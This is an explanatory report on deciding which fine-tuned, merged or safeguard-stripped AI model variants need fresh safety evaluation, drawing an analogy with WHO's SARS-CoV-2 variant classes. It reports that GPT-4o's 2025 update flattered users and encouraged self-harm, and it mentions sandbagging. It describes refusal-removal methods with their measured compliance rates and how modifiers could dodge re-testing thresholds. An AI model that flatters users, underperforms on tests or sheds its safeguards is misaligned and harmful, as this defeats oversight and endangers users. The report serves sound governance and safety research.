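# Deciding when a modified AI model needs a new safety evaluation

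## Derivative models and why they cannot all be re-evaluated

A derivative model, or model variant, is an AI model made by changing the weights of an existing one, called its base model or parent. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until a model produces useful output. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Anyone who holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, usually on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, which makes the model open-weight.

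Developers of the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and the results describe the weights tested. The developer and other people later change those weights, and somebody has to decide which of the new versions to test. Public health agencies face a similar choice with virus variants, which appear faster than laboratories can study them.

### How variants are made

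Fine-tuning means continuing a base model's training on new data. The new data might be a law firm's contracts or a game studio's dialogue. A program shows the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people train a small add-on instead. The usual kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The add-on is a small file that its maker can share separately, and a user can merge it into the base weights or leave it off.

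Fine-tuned models differ in both purpose and training method. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning weakens safeguards, examined popular variants of small models on Hugging Face. Some had been trained on example answers, some on pairs of better and worse answers, and some on tasks that a program can mark. They included coding assistants, cybersecurity tools, content filters and models trained on harmful data. The study selected documented models for diversity, so its sample shows the range of variants people make but not how common each kind is.

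Merging models requires no training. The simplest kind of merge averages two models of the same architecture, usually with a common ancestor, weight by weight: new weight = α × (weight in the first) + (1 − α) × (weight in the second), with α between 0 and 1. Quantization rounds a model's weights so that they take up less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, so the quantized version can run on much cheaper hardware. The aim is to keep the model's behaviour the same, but nearly every weight changes slightly. Some people also edit or retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests.

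Developers also make variants when they train a model further and release the new version under the old product name. These updates can go wrong even though the developer knows the model best. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. After release, outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

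These operations can be combined. One person might fine-tune a model, another might merge the result with a different model, and a third might quantize the merge and repost it under a new name. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that attribution becomes harder with each step. They also count a model as a derivative when it is wrapped in an agent, which is software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. This changes what the model can do without changing its weights.

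### What a full evaluation involves

Evaluators examine what a model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities) and how well its safeguards hold. A model can do well on one of these and still be dangerous. CSIS's policy primer, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several dangerous capabilities: knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. It adds that the science of measuring all this is not fully mature.

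The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) contains one of the more detailed public descriptions of what a safety evaluation involves. Companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Their evaluators have to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation) by giving it tools and more computing time, refining the prompts and fine-tuning it, trying at least as hard as a realistic misuser would. They also guard against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Then they attack the safeguards by jailbreaking the model (writing prompts that get around its refusals) and by training it further.

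Evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and sometimes to its internal computations. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications for team members are a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most risks. In most cases, the company must also bring in independent evaluators. Some questions can't be answered by computer-based tests alone and require laboratory trials. CSIS cites a trial with 153 participants that tested whether mid-2025 AI models helped people complete multistage biology work and found no significant effect.

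Actual testing windows are often shorter. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists periods disclosed by companies and testers, ranging from three working days for one outside tester of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 to about three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. An AI model did most of the compiling and a human only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. But testers also told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that some of them now get days where they used to get weeks.

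*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, estimates that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one, lasting several months, $1 million or more, both "with very high uncertainty". These audits cover company practices as well as the model, so testing the model alone should cost less.

The computing cost of ordinary ability tests gives a lower bound on the cost of re-evaluating a model. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one academic project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once, and eight runs of each, for statistical reliability, would cost about $320,000. That is about $36,000 per model, excluding any hazard tests. But in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that cheaper tests risk underestimating what a model can do in cyberattacks, as reported in MLex's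 *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### Why the result does not carry over

The case for selective re-evaluation has four steps:

1. Evaluators test one artifact, a particular set of weights with particular safeguards.
2. Modification can change the very properties that they measured.
3. Variants far outnumber the evaluations that anyone could carry out.
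4. So some rule has to choose which variants to evaluate again.

Toh and Jain state the first two steps most plainly. A released model A that passed its evaluation may have derivatives A₁ to Aₙ that would have failed, and with open weights no mechanism exists for evaluating those derivatives before people use them. They ran no experiment of their own and rely mostly on 2023 studies in which researchers removed safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

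That evidence concerns safeguards, so it is too narrow to support Toh and Jain's conclusion that evaluating a base model reveals little about its derivatives. If the original testers fine-tuned a version without safeguards for hazardous tasks and still found that it gave no useful help towards a weapon, someone who later removes the refusals from the public version exposes nothing those testers had not already seen. A thorough evaluation can therefore set an upper limit on what many variants can do. That limit no longer holds when a modifier adds skills using data or computing power beyond anything the testers tried, and there is no comparable limit for propensities. How much of a result still applies depends on what the evaluators measured and what the modifier did afterwards, and these differences are grounds for testing some variants before others.

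There are far too many derivative models to re-evaluate them all. Public repositories host millions of models, as Toh and Jain note, and a substantial share of them descend from a comparatively small number of base releases. By comparison, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it evaluated a little over 30 advanced models in its first two years of testing. If it spent its entire budget on limited audits at $300,000 each, it could buy roughly 300 a year. Automation will lower the price of an audit, but the price would have to fall several thousandfold for that budget to cover millions of models.

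The last step follows almost automatically, because an agency that tests nothing after release, or only the models that turn up in the news, is already following a rule, even if nobody has examined it. Toh and Jain instead argue that developers should not publish the weights of frontier models at all. That would shrink the future supply of powerful variants, but it would not affect weights already in circulation or developers' own updates. Toh and Jain also concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless.

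The main objection is that most variants are harmless, so a general duty to re-evaluate would fall on people who pose no danger. Casper and colleagues put the number of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. That is a small fraction of the millions of hosted models, although it leaves out models whose makers weakened safeguards by accident. In its 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA credited open models with letting developers with few resources take part and letting users avoid handing their data to a third party. An adapter may cost its maker a few hundred dollars. If publishing it required a $300,000 audit, most makers would stop, or would post their work somewhere with less documentation.

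This seems right as an argument against testing everything. European officials accepted a version of it. When someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act, the Code's transparency chapter limits their commitments to the modification itself, for reasons of proportionality. But the objection doesn't apply to selective testing, and it weakens as models improve. Toh and Jain agree that unguarded variants of weak models are tolerable, because they can do only limited harm. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites an international assessment that puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. As base models get stronger, just as many variants may be harmless, but each harmful one may do more damage.

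*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the original assessment specify which changes to a model would require another review. A certificate would list those changes, along with the model version, the safety configuration and how the model reaches its users. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreement yet on which changes to list.

### Who decides

The original developer knows the most about a model because it has the training data, the earlier test results and usually a version without safeguards. If it keeps the weights private, it also controls every copy, so it can test an update before switching users over and reverse it afterwards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the EU Code commit to lighter evaluations at trigger points they set themselves. They repeat the full process when their reasons for judging the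 risk acceptable no longer hold, or when people's use of the model has changed substantially.

A developer loses most of that control over an open-weight model once it is first downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update, but it has no way to withdraw gpt-oss. The developer of an open-weight model is left mainly with the licence and any acceptable-use policy. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found such a policy for only 106. They doubt that courts would enforce many of these policies, and they note that open-weight developers often lack practical means to detect what others do with their models. So even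 a developer that makes good decisions about its own updates can mostly only give advice about other people's variants.

A hosting platform can see every variant uploaded to it, including those the parent model's developer misses. It can require information about lineage as a condition of hosting, test the uploaded file, attach a warning, restrict downloads or take the model down. At present it requires little. Nearly all of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined had a model card, the descriptive page that accompanies an upload, but the section on risks is optional and often thin. The platform controls only what is on its own servers, and a modifier it turns away can go elsewhere. It is still well placed to act. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an article in Tech Policy Press, points out that most users get open models through hosts like Hugging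 Face or run them on large cloud services, and that a US ban could reach both.

Only a regulator can compel a provider to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over providers of the most advanced models. Its AI Office can demand information and access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The office prefers to begin with technical talks, and the Commission can make the promises a company gives in a formal dialogue binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. Where no such law applies, outside testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they test, a weakness a former evaluator described to Axios. Even a recall order binds only the provider and does not remove copies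 of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a regulator gains most by deciding early, while a variant still has few users.

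## How health agencies decide which virus variants need attention

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, mutates as it spreads. Most mutations have little or no effect on how it behaves, but a few have helped it spread faster or evade immunity from vaccines and earlier infections. Laboratories read the virus's genome in patients' samples and post the sequences in public databases such as GISAID. The World Health Organization (WHO) must then pick out the few lineages that merit laboratory and field studies. According to WHO's *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 variants*, it formed an expert group for this in June 2020 and began sorting variants into classes late that year.

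### The three classes

WHO's *Updated working definitions and primary actions for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2023) defines three classes: variant under monitoring, variant of interest and variant of concern.

A variant under monitoring has genetic changes that experts suspect alter the virus's characteristics, and it shows early signs of outgrowing other circulating variants in at least one WHO region. The evidence that it behaves differently is still unclear. A variant with too few sequences to estimate its growth can also qualify if it has an unusually large number of mutations at sites that antibodies recognise. For such a variant, WHO also requires evidence of community transmission in at least two countries within two to four weeks, such as cases with no link to travel or traces in wastewater. WHO's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) variant data* describes the class as a signal to health authorities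 that a variant may need priority attention.

To be a WHO variant of interest, a variant must have genetic changes that are known or predicted to affect transmissibility, virulence, antibody evasion, response to treatment or detectability. It must also be outgrowing other variants in more than one WHO region, with its share and the number of cases both rising, or have some other apparent effect on the epidemic that suggests an emerging risk to global public health.

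A variant of concern meets the definition of a variant of interest and has also gone through a risk assessment by WHO's Technical Advisory Group on Virus Evolution. The group must find, with moderate or high confidence, at least one of the following in comparison with other variants:

- more severe disease;
- a change in the epidemic that substantially weakens health systems' ability to care for patients and so calls for major public health interventions;
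- a significant fall in the protection that vaccines give against severe disease.

Each class comes with a list of actions.

| Class | WHO's main actions | Member states' main actions |
|---|---|---|
| Variant under monitoring | Review the variant's global epidemiology; track its spread and characteristics | Inform WHO; submit complete genome sequences to a public database |
| Variant of interest | Review and track as above; compare the variant's characteristics and risk with those of others; help laboratories share virus samples; coordinate laboratory studies if necessary | Inform WHO and submit sequences as above; investigate cases in the field; run laboratory assessments as capacity allows; share virus samples |
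| Variant of concern | Compare characteristics and risk together with the advisory group; coordinate further laboratory studies; announce the designation to states and the public; review WHO's own guidance; help laboratories share samples | Report the first cases under the International Health Regulations; submit sequences; share samples; run field and laboratory studies where capacity exists |

Nearly all of these actions are ways of learning more about the variant. They don't include measures such as closing borders or schools, which governments decide on themselves.

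The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) uses the same three classes for the EU and the wider European Economic Area. It grades the evidence that genetic changes matter as weak for a variant under monitoring, low to moderate for a variant of interest, and moderate to high for a variant of concern. All three classes require a predicted growth advantage, and the expected effect on the epidemic goes from unclear to possible to likely. ECDC carries out a formal risk assessment only for the two upper classes. A variant therefore moves up largely because the evidence about it gets stronger, which can happen without any further change in the virus.

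### Why WHO rewrote the definitions

In February 2021, WHO had only two classes of variant, interest and concern. WHO's *COVID-19 Weekly Epidemiological Update* (2021) explained that WHO had set the threshold for interest fairly low, to keep surveillance sensitive, and the threshold for concern high, to avoid wasting limited resources on noise. A variant qualified for interest, even without a growth advantage, if it had mutations with suspected effects and had either caused several cases or clusters or been found in more than one country. It qualified for concern if a comparison with other viruses showed that it was more transmissible or more virulent, caused different symptoms, or made tests, vaccines, treatments or public health measures less effective. WHO could also put a variant in either class on its experts' judgement alone.

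By November 2021, WHO required a variant to be growing before it could be a variant of interest, and to have a change significant for global public health before it could be a variant of concern. But greater transmissibility alone could make a variant one of concern. That criterion is a poor filter for a virus that keeps evolving, because a variant usually has to spread faster than other variants to replace them.

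The March 2023 revision removed that route. WHO (2023) said it wanted to reserve the "variant of concern" class for major evolutionary steps that require major public health interventions. Faster spread now counts towards that class only if it puts health systems under heavy strain, and a drop in vaccine effectiveness counts only if it reduces protection against severe disease. The failure of a diagnostic test was enough on its own in 2021 but no longer is.

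In the same revision, WHO stopped applying Omicron's label to its descendants. Until then, every descendant of Omicron, the variant that became dominant worldwide in the winter of 2021–22, belonged to the same variant of concern. Omicron viruses had made up more than 98% of published sequences since February 2022, so the label covered practically everything in circulation and could not distinguish a descendant with new properties from its parents. From 15 March 2023, WHO classified each descendant on its own evidence, and it made XBB.1.5 a variant of interest. WHO stressed that Omicron was still a threat to public health and that it had made the change to identify any new threat beyond Omicron.

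In October 2023 WHO revised only the monitoring class, whose wording has since included the provision for heavily mutated variants with few sequences. BA.2.86, a descendant of Omicron, shows why early attention to such variants is useful. WHO put it under monitoring in mid-August 2023, and by early November its family had grown from 1.8% to 8.9% of global sequences in about a month. WHO then raised it to a variant of interest, as CIDRAP's *WHO upgrades BA.2.86 to COVID-19 variant of interest as US proportions grow* reported. One further mutation in this lineage produced JN.1, which displaced the dominant lineages.

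Under the narrower definitions, a variant can become the most common in the world and stay in the lowest class, "under monitoring", if it behaves much like its predecessors. WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* of December 2025 put the variant XFG at 70–80% of reported sequences in most regions, and XFG was still in that class.

### How a risk evaluation works

WHO's advisers assess growth advantage, antibody escape and severity separately. They give each a level of risk and confidence, with reasons, before making an overall judgement. Since November 2024 they have also done this for variants under monitoring, because few new variants now meet the definition of a variant of interest. WHO (2025) published a typical assessment in May 2025 for NB.1.8.1, which it compared mainly with LP.8.1, the most common variant at the time.

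Growth advantage is a matter of relative speed. Let p be a variant's share of sequences. If the variant has a constant advantage over everything else in circulation, its odds, p/(1 − p), multiply by the same factor every week, so that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + st,

where t is time in weeks, a depends on the starting share and s measures the advantage. Statisticians estimate s by fitting this line to the sequence counts, a method called logistic regression. NB.1.8.1 rose from 2.5% to 10.7% of global sequences between the weeks of 31 March and 21 April 2025. Its odds therefore grew almost fivefold in three weeks. The advisers rated the risk from growth as moderate, because the variant was gaining in every region that shared data consistently. They had low confidence, because the expansion had only just begun and they had 518 sequences in all. A rising share also doesn't show that infections are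 rising, since a variant can gain on its rivals in a shrinking epidemic.

Laboratories measure antibody escape by mixing blood plasma from people whose infection or vaccination history is known with a pseudovirus. This safer stand-in for the real virus carries the variant's spike protein, the main target of antibodies. Plasma was about 1.5 times less effective at neutralising NB.1.8.1 than a close relative of LP.8.1. The advisers rated this a low risk, but again had low confidence in the rating because the data came from one study of two groups of people.

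Nobody had published a study of how ill NB.1.8.1 made people. The advisers still rated the risk from severity as low because hospital data showed no increase in intensive care admissions or in deaths per hospitalised patient. They had low confidence in this rating too, and pointed out that countries were reporting much less hospital data than before. The overall rating was low, meaning that NB.1.8.1 added little risk beyond that of the variants already circulating.

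Confidence can differ between the three questions. In August 2023, WHO had high confidence that a variant called EG.5 was growing fast but low confidence in its ratings for escape and severity (WHO, 2023). Growth is the easiest to establish because it needs only sequences. Subissi, von Gottberg and colleagues explain in *An early warning system for emerging SARS-CoV-2 variants* that severity takes longest because the figures depend on who gets tested, the quality of care and how much immunity patients already have. Subissi and many of the co-authors advised WHO on variants, and they warn that a variant can spread faster than anyone can assess it.

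### Two slow cases and a fast one

PJ.2.1 is a recent example, with the earliest known sample dating from 25 May 2026. Greenwood (2026), in *Perijove COVID*, reports that it rose from 3.7% of Canadian samples in mid-August to 25.7% in late October, and from 1.4% to 13.8% in the United States between August and October. The odds of a sample being PJ.2.1 therefore rose about ninefold in Canada and elevenfold in the United States.

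WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring* rated the additional global risk from PJ.2.1 as low, with low confidence. Laboratory studies found little extra antibody escape, and blood from recently vaccinated people neutralised the variant. There was too little clinical evidence to tell whether it caused more severe disease. Савенко (2026), in *ВОЗ оценила риск от PJ.2.1 как низкий, почему наблюдение продолжается*, a Russian news report on the full evaluation of 19 November, reports that the advisers rated the risk from growth as moderate and from severity as low. They had 722 sequences from 18 countries. ECDC also lists PJ.2.1 as under monitoring, although only four countries in its area had enough data to estimate variant shares.

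A finding of low risk with low confidence is coherent because the experts saw no sign of unusual danger but had too little evidence to rule it out. It leads to more surveillance and a reassessment when hospital data arrive.

BA.3.2 looked much more alarming from its mutations and laboratory results. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2*, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report by Shakya, Ma and colleagues, traces it to a sample taken from a five-year-old boy in South Africa on 22 November 2024. Its spike protein differs from those in the 2025–26 vaccines by 70 to 75 mutations, and it evades antibodies well in the laboratory. By 11 February 2026 it had reached at least 23 countries, and it had made up about 30% of sequences in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands over the winter. But COVID-19 was not much more common in those three countries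 than in earlier years.

WHO found no sustained growth advantage when it first assessed BA.3.2 in December 2025, according to *8 things you need to know about the BA.3.2 ‘Cicada’ variant* (Geddes, 2026). Shakya and colleagues offer a possible reason. Two laboratory studies found that BA.3.2 binds less well than competing variants to the receptor the virus uses to enter human cells, and that it enters lung cells less easily. By May 2026 its global share was rising, but WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) reported no substantial accompanying increase in disease. The evidence so far has supported the decision to monitor BA.3.2 without raising an alarm.

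BA.3.2 also shows how slowly evidence can arrive. CDC's *Reported global detections of the SARS-CoV-2 BA.3.2 variant since initial report* lists 106 days between the first South African sample and its public report, compared with 6 days for the first Dutch sample. In most affected US states, wastewater testing detected the variant many weeks before any patient's sample did. By February 2026, CDC had counted 132 positive wastewater samples from 25 states but only five patients with the variant.

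WHO designated Omicron a variant of concern on 26 November 2021, two days after South Africa reported it from a sample collected on 9 November. WHO's advisory group met the same day, when governments were already restricting travel from southern Africa. WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) lists the evidence: many mutations, early signs of more frequent reinfection, and rising case numbers in almost every South African province. Laboratories could also track Omicron without sequencing it, because one widely used test detected only two of its three target genes in this variant. By that marker, Omicron was spreading faster than variants had in previous surges.

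The statement contains no finding on severity, and under the 2021 definitions WHO didn't need one. Under the 2023 definitions, WHO would have had to show, with at least moderate confidence, an effect on severity, health systems or vaccine protection, which it could hardly have done in two days. Omicron was less virulent than earlier variants, but it infected so many people that hospitalisations surged anyway. WHO was right to decide quickly. The stricter rule would probably have delayed the decision, because a rule that filters out false alarms also delays the response to some real threats.

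Omicron had about 32 mutations in its spike protein, fewer than half as many as BA.3.2, though the two counts use different reference viruses. The main difference was that, in November 2021, there was evidence that Omicron was spreading rapidly. Subissi and colleagues describe a case similar to BA.3.2 in Theta, a variant of interest that had several of the mutations experts feared most but hardly spread. They conclude that genome data alone cannot establish that a variant is of concern.

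### What carries over to AI models

WHO and ECDC wrote these rules for a virus. Applying them to AI models is an inference from how the rules work, and that inference is stronger for some parts of the rules than for others.

WHO's method of comparing a new variant with those already circulating carries over well to AI models. Every SARS-CoV-2 variant can kill people, so WHO assesses how much risk a new one adds. A hosting platform can do the same for a new fine-tune, which changes little if anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards. But when each version is only slightly worse than the last, every evaluation can find low additional risk while the total risk climbs. Evaluators would therefore need to compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the models currently available.

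Keeping evidence of spread separate from evidence of harm is just as useful. Download counts roughly indicate how many people might be using a model variant, and tests show what it could help them do. If a platform combined the two into one score, its staff could not tell a popular harmless model from an obscure dangerous one. They might need to test the popular model because so many people rely on it, but remove the obscure one immediately.

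WHO's rule for combining the evidence should not be applied to AI models. Under that rule, a virus variant can't become a variant of interest or concern unless it is growing or already affecting the epidemic. This makes sense for viruses, because a variant that infects few people harms few. But if a model variant gives real help with building a weapon, a single determined user could do serious harm with it. A sufficiently bad test result should therefore be enough to place a model variant under the highest level of scrutiny, however few people have downloaded it. WHO's closest provision covers heavily mutated variants with few sequences, but it leads only to monitoring.

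Model evaluators could adopt, almost unchanged, the practice of stating how confident they are in each risk rating. If a ten-minute automated test and a month of expert work both find nothing dangerous, the risk rating should be the same but the confidence very different. Copying WHO's habit of rating severity as low when nobody has studied it would be a mistake, though, and "unknown" is a better starting point for an untested model variant. WHO's approach is defensible for a virus because many related lineages have caused similar illness and hospitals would probably notice a sharp change. People who misuse a model rarely report which version they used, so a lack of reports is much weaker evidence of low severity.

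Health agencies also need a way to remove variants from such a list. According to a record kept by Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, WHO made Kappa a variant of interest in April 2021 and retired the label that September. It retired the labels for Lambda and Mu in March 2022. The end of automatic labelling for Omicron's descendants matters even more for AI models. Many models descend from a few base models, so a warning that passed automatically to every descendant of a worrying base model could soon cover much of a platform and not help anyone choose what to test.

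The grounds for removing a label would have to be different for AI models, however. WHO's labels reflect whether a variant still circulates, and a virus variant that stops infecting people is gone for most purposes. But a model's weights work as well after five years on a disk as on the day of release, so a fall in downloads is a poor reason to stop watching a dangerous model variant. Good reasons would include a fuller evaluation that clears it or the release of freely available models that make it irrelevant.

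### Where viruses and models differ

Virus mutations arise by accident, and those that help the virus spread become common, whereas people modify AI models on purpose. WHO can start from the fact that most mutations have little effect, but it is unsafe to assume the same of a model that someone has retrained to stop refusing requests. People who modify models can also read the rules, so if a platform re-tests every model that has changed by more than a certain amount, someone can avoid the test by staying just under that amount. On the other hand, people who remove a model's refusals often advertise the fact to attract users, which gives evaluators a clue that health agencies don't have with viruses.

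A virus's genome records its ancestry, so scientists could identify BA.3.2 as a descendant of BA.3, a lineage that had circulated only briefly in 2021 and 2022, without anyone telling them what happened in the years between. The listed parent of a model variant is usually whatever the uploader enters on its page, and the uploader can leave the entry blank or get it wrong. Investigators who have the model file can compare its weights with those of likely parents, but outsiders don't have the file if a company offers the model only as an online service.

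Ancestry is an imperfect guide even for viruses. Subissi and colleagues noted in 2022 that the variants of concern had not descended from the variants dominant just before them. A regulator that tracked only the descendants of the most popular AI models could likewise miss a dangerous one.

Merged models partly resemble recombinant viruses, which form when two variants infect the same person and their genomes combine. The variant NB.1.8.1 descends from a recombinant. A recombinant genome consists of stretches from one parent or the other, and scientists can often find where they join, whereas averaging two models makes every weight a mixture of both. Recombination also depends on chance, but anyone can choose to merge two compatible models, even if different people trained them for unrelated purposes. Subissi and colleagues say that nobody can predict whether a given recombinant will spread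 more easily, and the behaviour of a merged model may be no easier to predict from its parents.

A rising share of downloads can't be interpreted as a growth advantage for a model variant. Unlike a download, an infection is a harm in itself and causes further infections, which is why the odds of a fitter virus variant tend to grow by a steady factor. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because a program may fetch the same file a thousand times for one user, while a company may serve a million users from a single download. Virus variants compete for people to infect, so when one gains share the others lose it, but a new model variant doesn't remove the copies people already have. A high download count is still a reason to look at a model sooner.

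The last difference favours model evaluators, who can look for evidence of harm before a model spreads. Health agencies learn how severe a variant is mainly by waiting for people to fall ill. They can test pseudoviruses, animals and stored blood in the meantime, but Subissi and colleagues say it is unclear how well results in animals match severity in people. An evaluator who has a model's weights can test that exact model before anyone else uses it, and can repeat the test as often as the budget allows. A platform could also run a short test on a suspicious upload before making it public. The results may still be wrong if the evaluators fail to draw out the model's full ability.

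## What modification does to a model's abilities and safeguards

A modification can make a model more dangerous in three ways. It can add a capability that the base model lacked. It can weaken the safeguards, so that people can access knowledge the model already had. It can also change the model's propensities, so that the model deceives people or gives harmful advice to users who ask innocent questions.

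A thorough test of the base model without its safeguards already covers variants that have only lost their refusals, but not variants with new skills or altered propensities. Most published experiments count refusals, which are easy to measure, so the evidence is much better for lost safeguards than for the other two changes.

### When someone removes the safeguards on purpose

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested eleven chat models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families before and after removing their safeguards. The models had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights.

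The team measured two rates for each model. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, but they test knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that a model answers, out of a set of 1,111. The team multiplied the two:

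effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A model that refuses every dangerous request scores zero, even if it has extensive knowledge. The safety gap is a model's score without safeguards minus its score with them.

The table gives the biology results for five Llama models, using the only removal method the team could apply at every size. The last three columns come from multiplying and subtracting the published rates.

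| Llama model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Score before | Score after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

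The modification changed how readily the models answered but had little effect on their knowledge, as measured by accuracy. A second removal method raised compliance on the biology requests to between 98% and 100% in every model with at least 7 billion weights except the largest, on which the team could not get it to work. This method also preserved the quality of ordinary answers, whereas the method in the table typically reduced it by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models.

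Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with model size. In the table, the score after removal rises at every step, but the gap narrows between 8 billion and 70 billion weights because the 70-billion model already answered 18% of the dangerous requests with its safeguards on. An earlier 70-billion version answered 39%, and its gap was only 0.34, about the same as the smallest model's. In the Qwen family, the gap grows from below zero at 0.5 billion weights to about 0.6 at 32 billion and 72 billion. The smallest Qwen model answered 74% of the requests as released, so it had hardly any safeguards to lose. A small gap can mean either that a model has little knowledge or that its safeguards never worked. The score after removal is more useful for deciding what to test.

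That score is a rough proxy. Guessing on a four-option question gives 25%, so the smallest Llama model's 57% overstates what it knows. The two rates also come from different questions, and a model may be less accurate on the requests that matter most. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the researchers' summary for general readers, adds that their small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do. The models are now old, and much more capable ones are available. But the pattern should hold for any model that has dangerous knowledge and relies mainly on trained refusals to withhold it.

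Published variants show a similar jump. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested weakened safeguards, and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with about 43 million recorded downloads. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of these models and to five unmodified ones. The modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. On requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for phishing, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Size made no consistent difference to compliance, and the sixth most compliant model had about 14 billion weights, fewer than many that refused more often.

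This comparison is looser than the toolkit's because the study compared group averages instead of matching each modified model with its parent. Some of the requests also concerned disinformation or topics that Chinese rules restrict, which have little to do with weapons. Sokhansanj chose the 20 models to cover the main families and favoured large, recent ones, so 80% is not an estimate for all 8,608. The search terms included "roleplay", which probably caught some models whose makers had no interest in removing safeguards. These figures come from the original October 2025 article, and Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page correction to it on 14 January 2026.

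### When safeguards weaken by accident

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless and the person doing the training does not intend to weaken them. If fine-tuning always had this effect, a platform would have to treat every fine-tuned model as if it had no safeguards.

Later work confirms that the effect can be severe. Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on examples that contained only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals. In one set of runs, the share of dangerous biology requests that the models answered rose from 0% to 86% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 3% to 77% for the 405-billion model, and from 2% to only 26% for the 1-billion model. However, the toolkit tunes its training settings automatically, so these results may be worse than is typical.

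*Safety Direction Adapter* found more mixed results in public fine-tunes. It scored eight variants of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B from 0 to 100 on 15 benchmarks. On average, the Llama variants lost 4.9 points for responding safely to harmful requests and 4.8 for responding safely to requests about cyberattacks. The Qwen variants gained 0.7 points on the first score and lost 2.3 on the second. The Llama averages overstate the effect of fine-tuning because one of the eight variants is the base model that precedes the chat version used for comparison. Without it, the average losses shrink to about 3.1 and 0.6 points.

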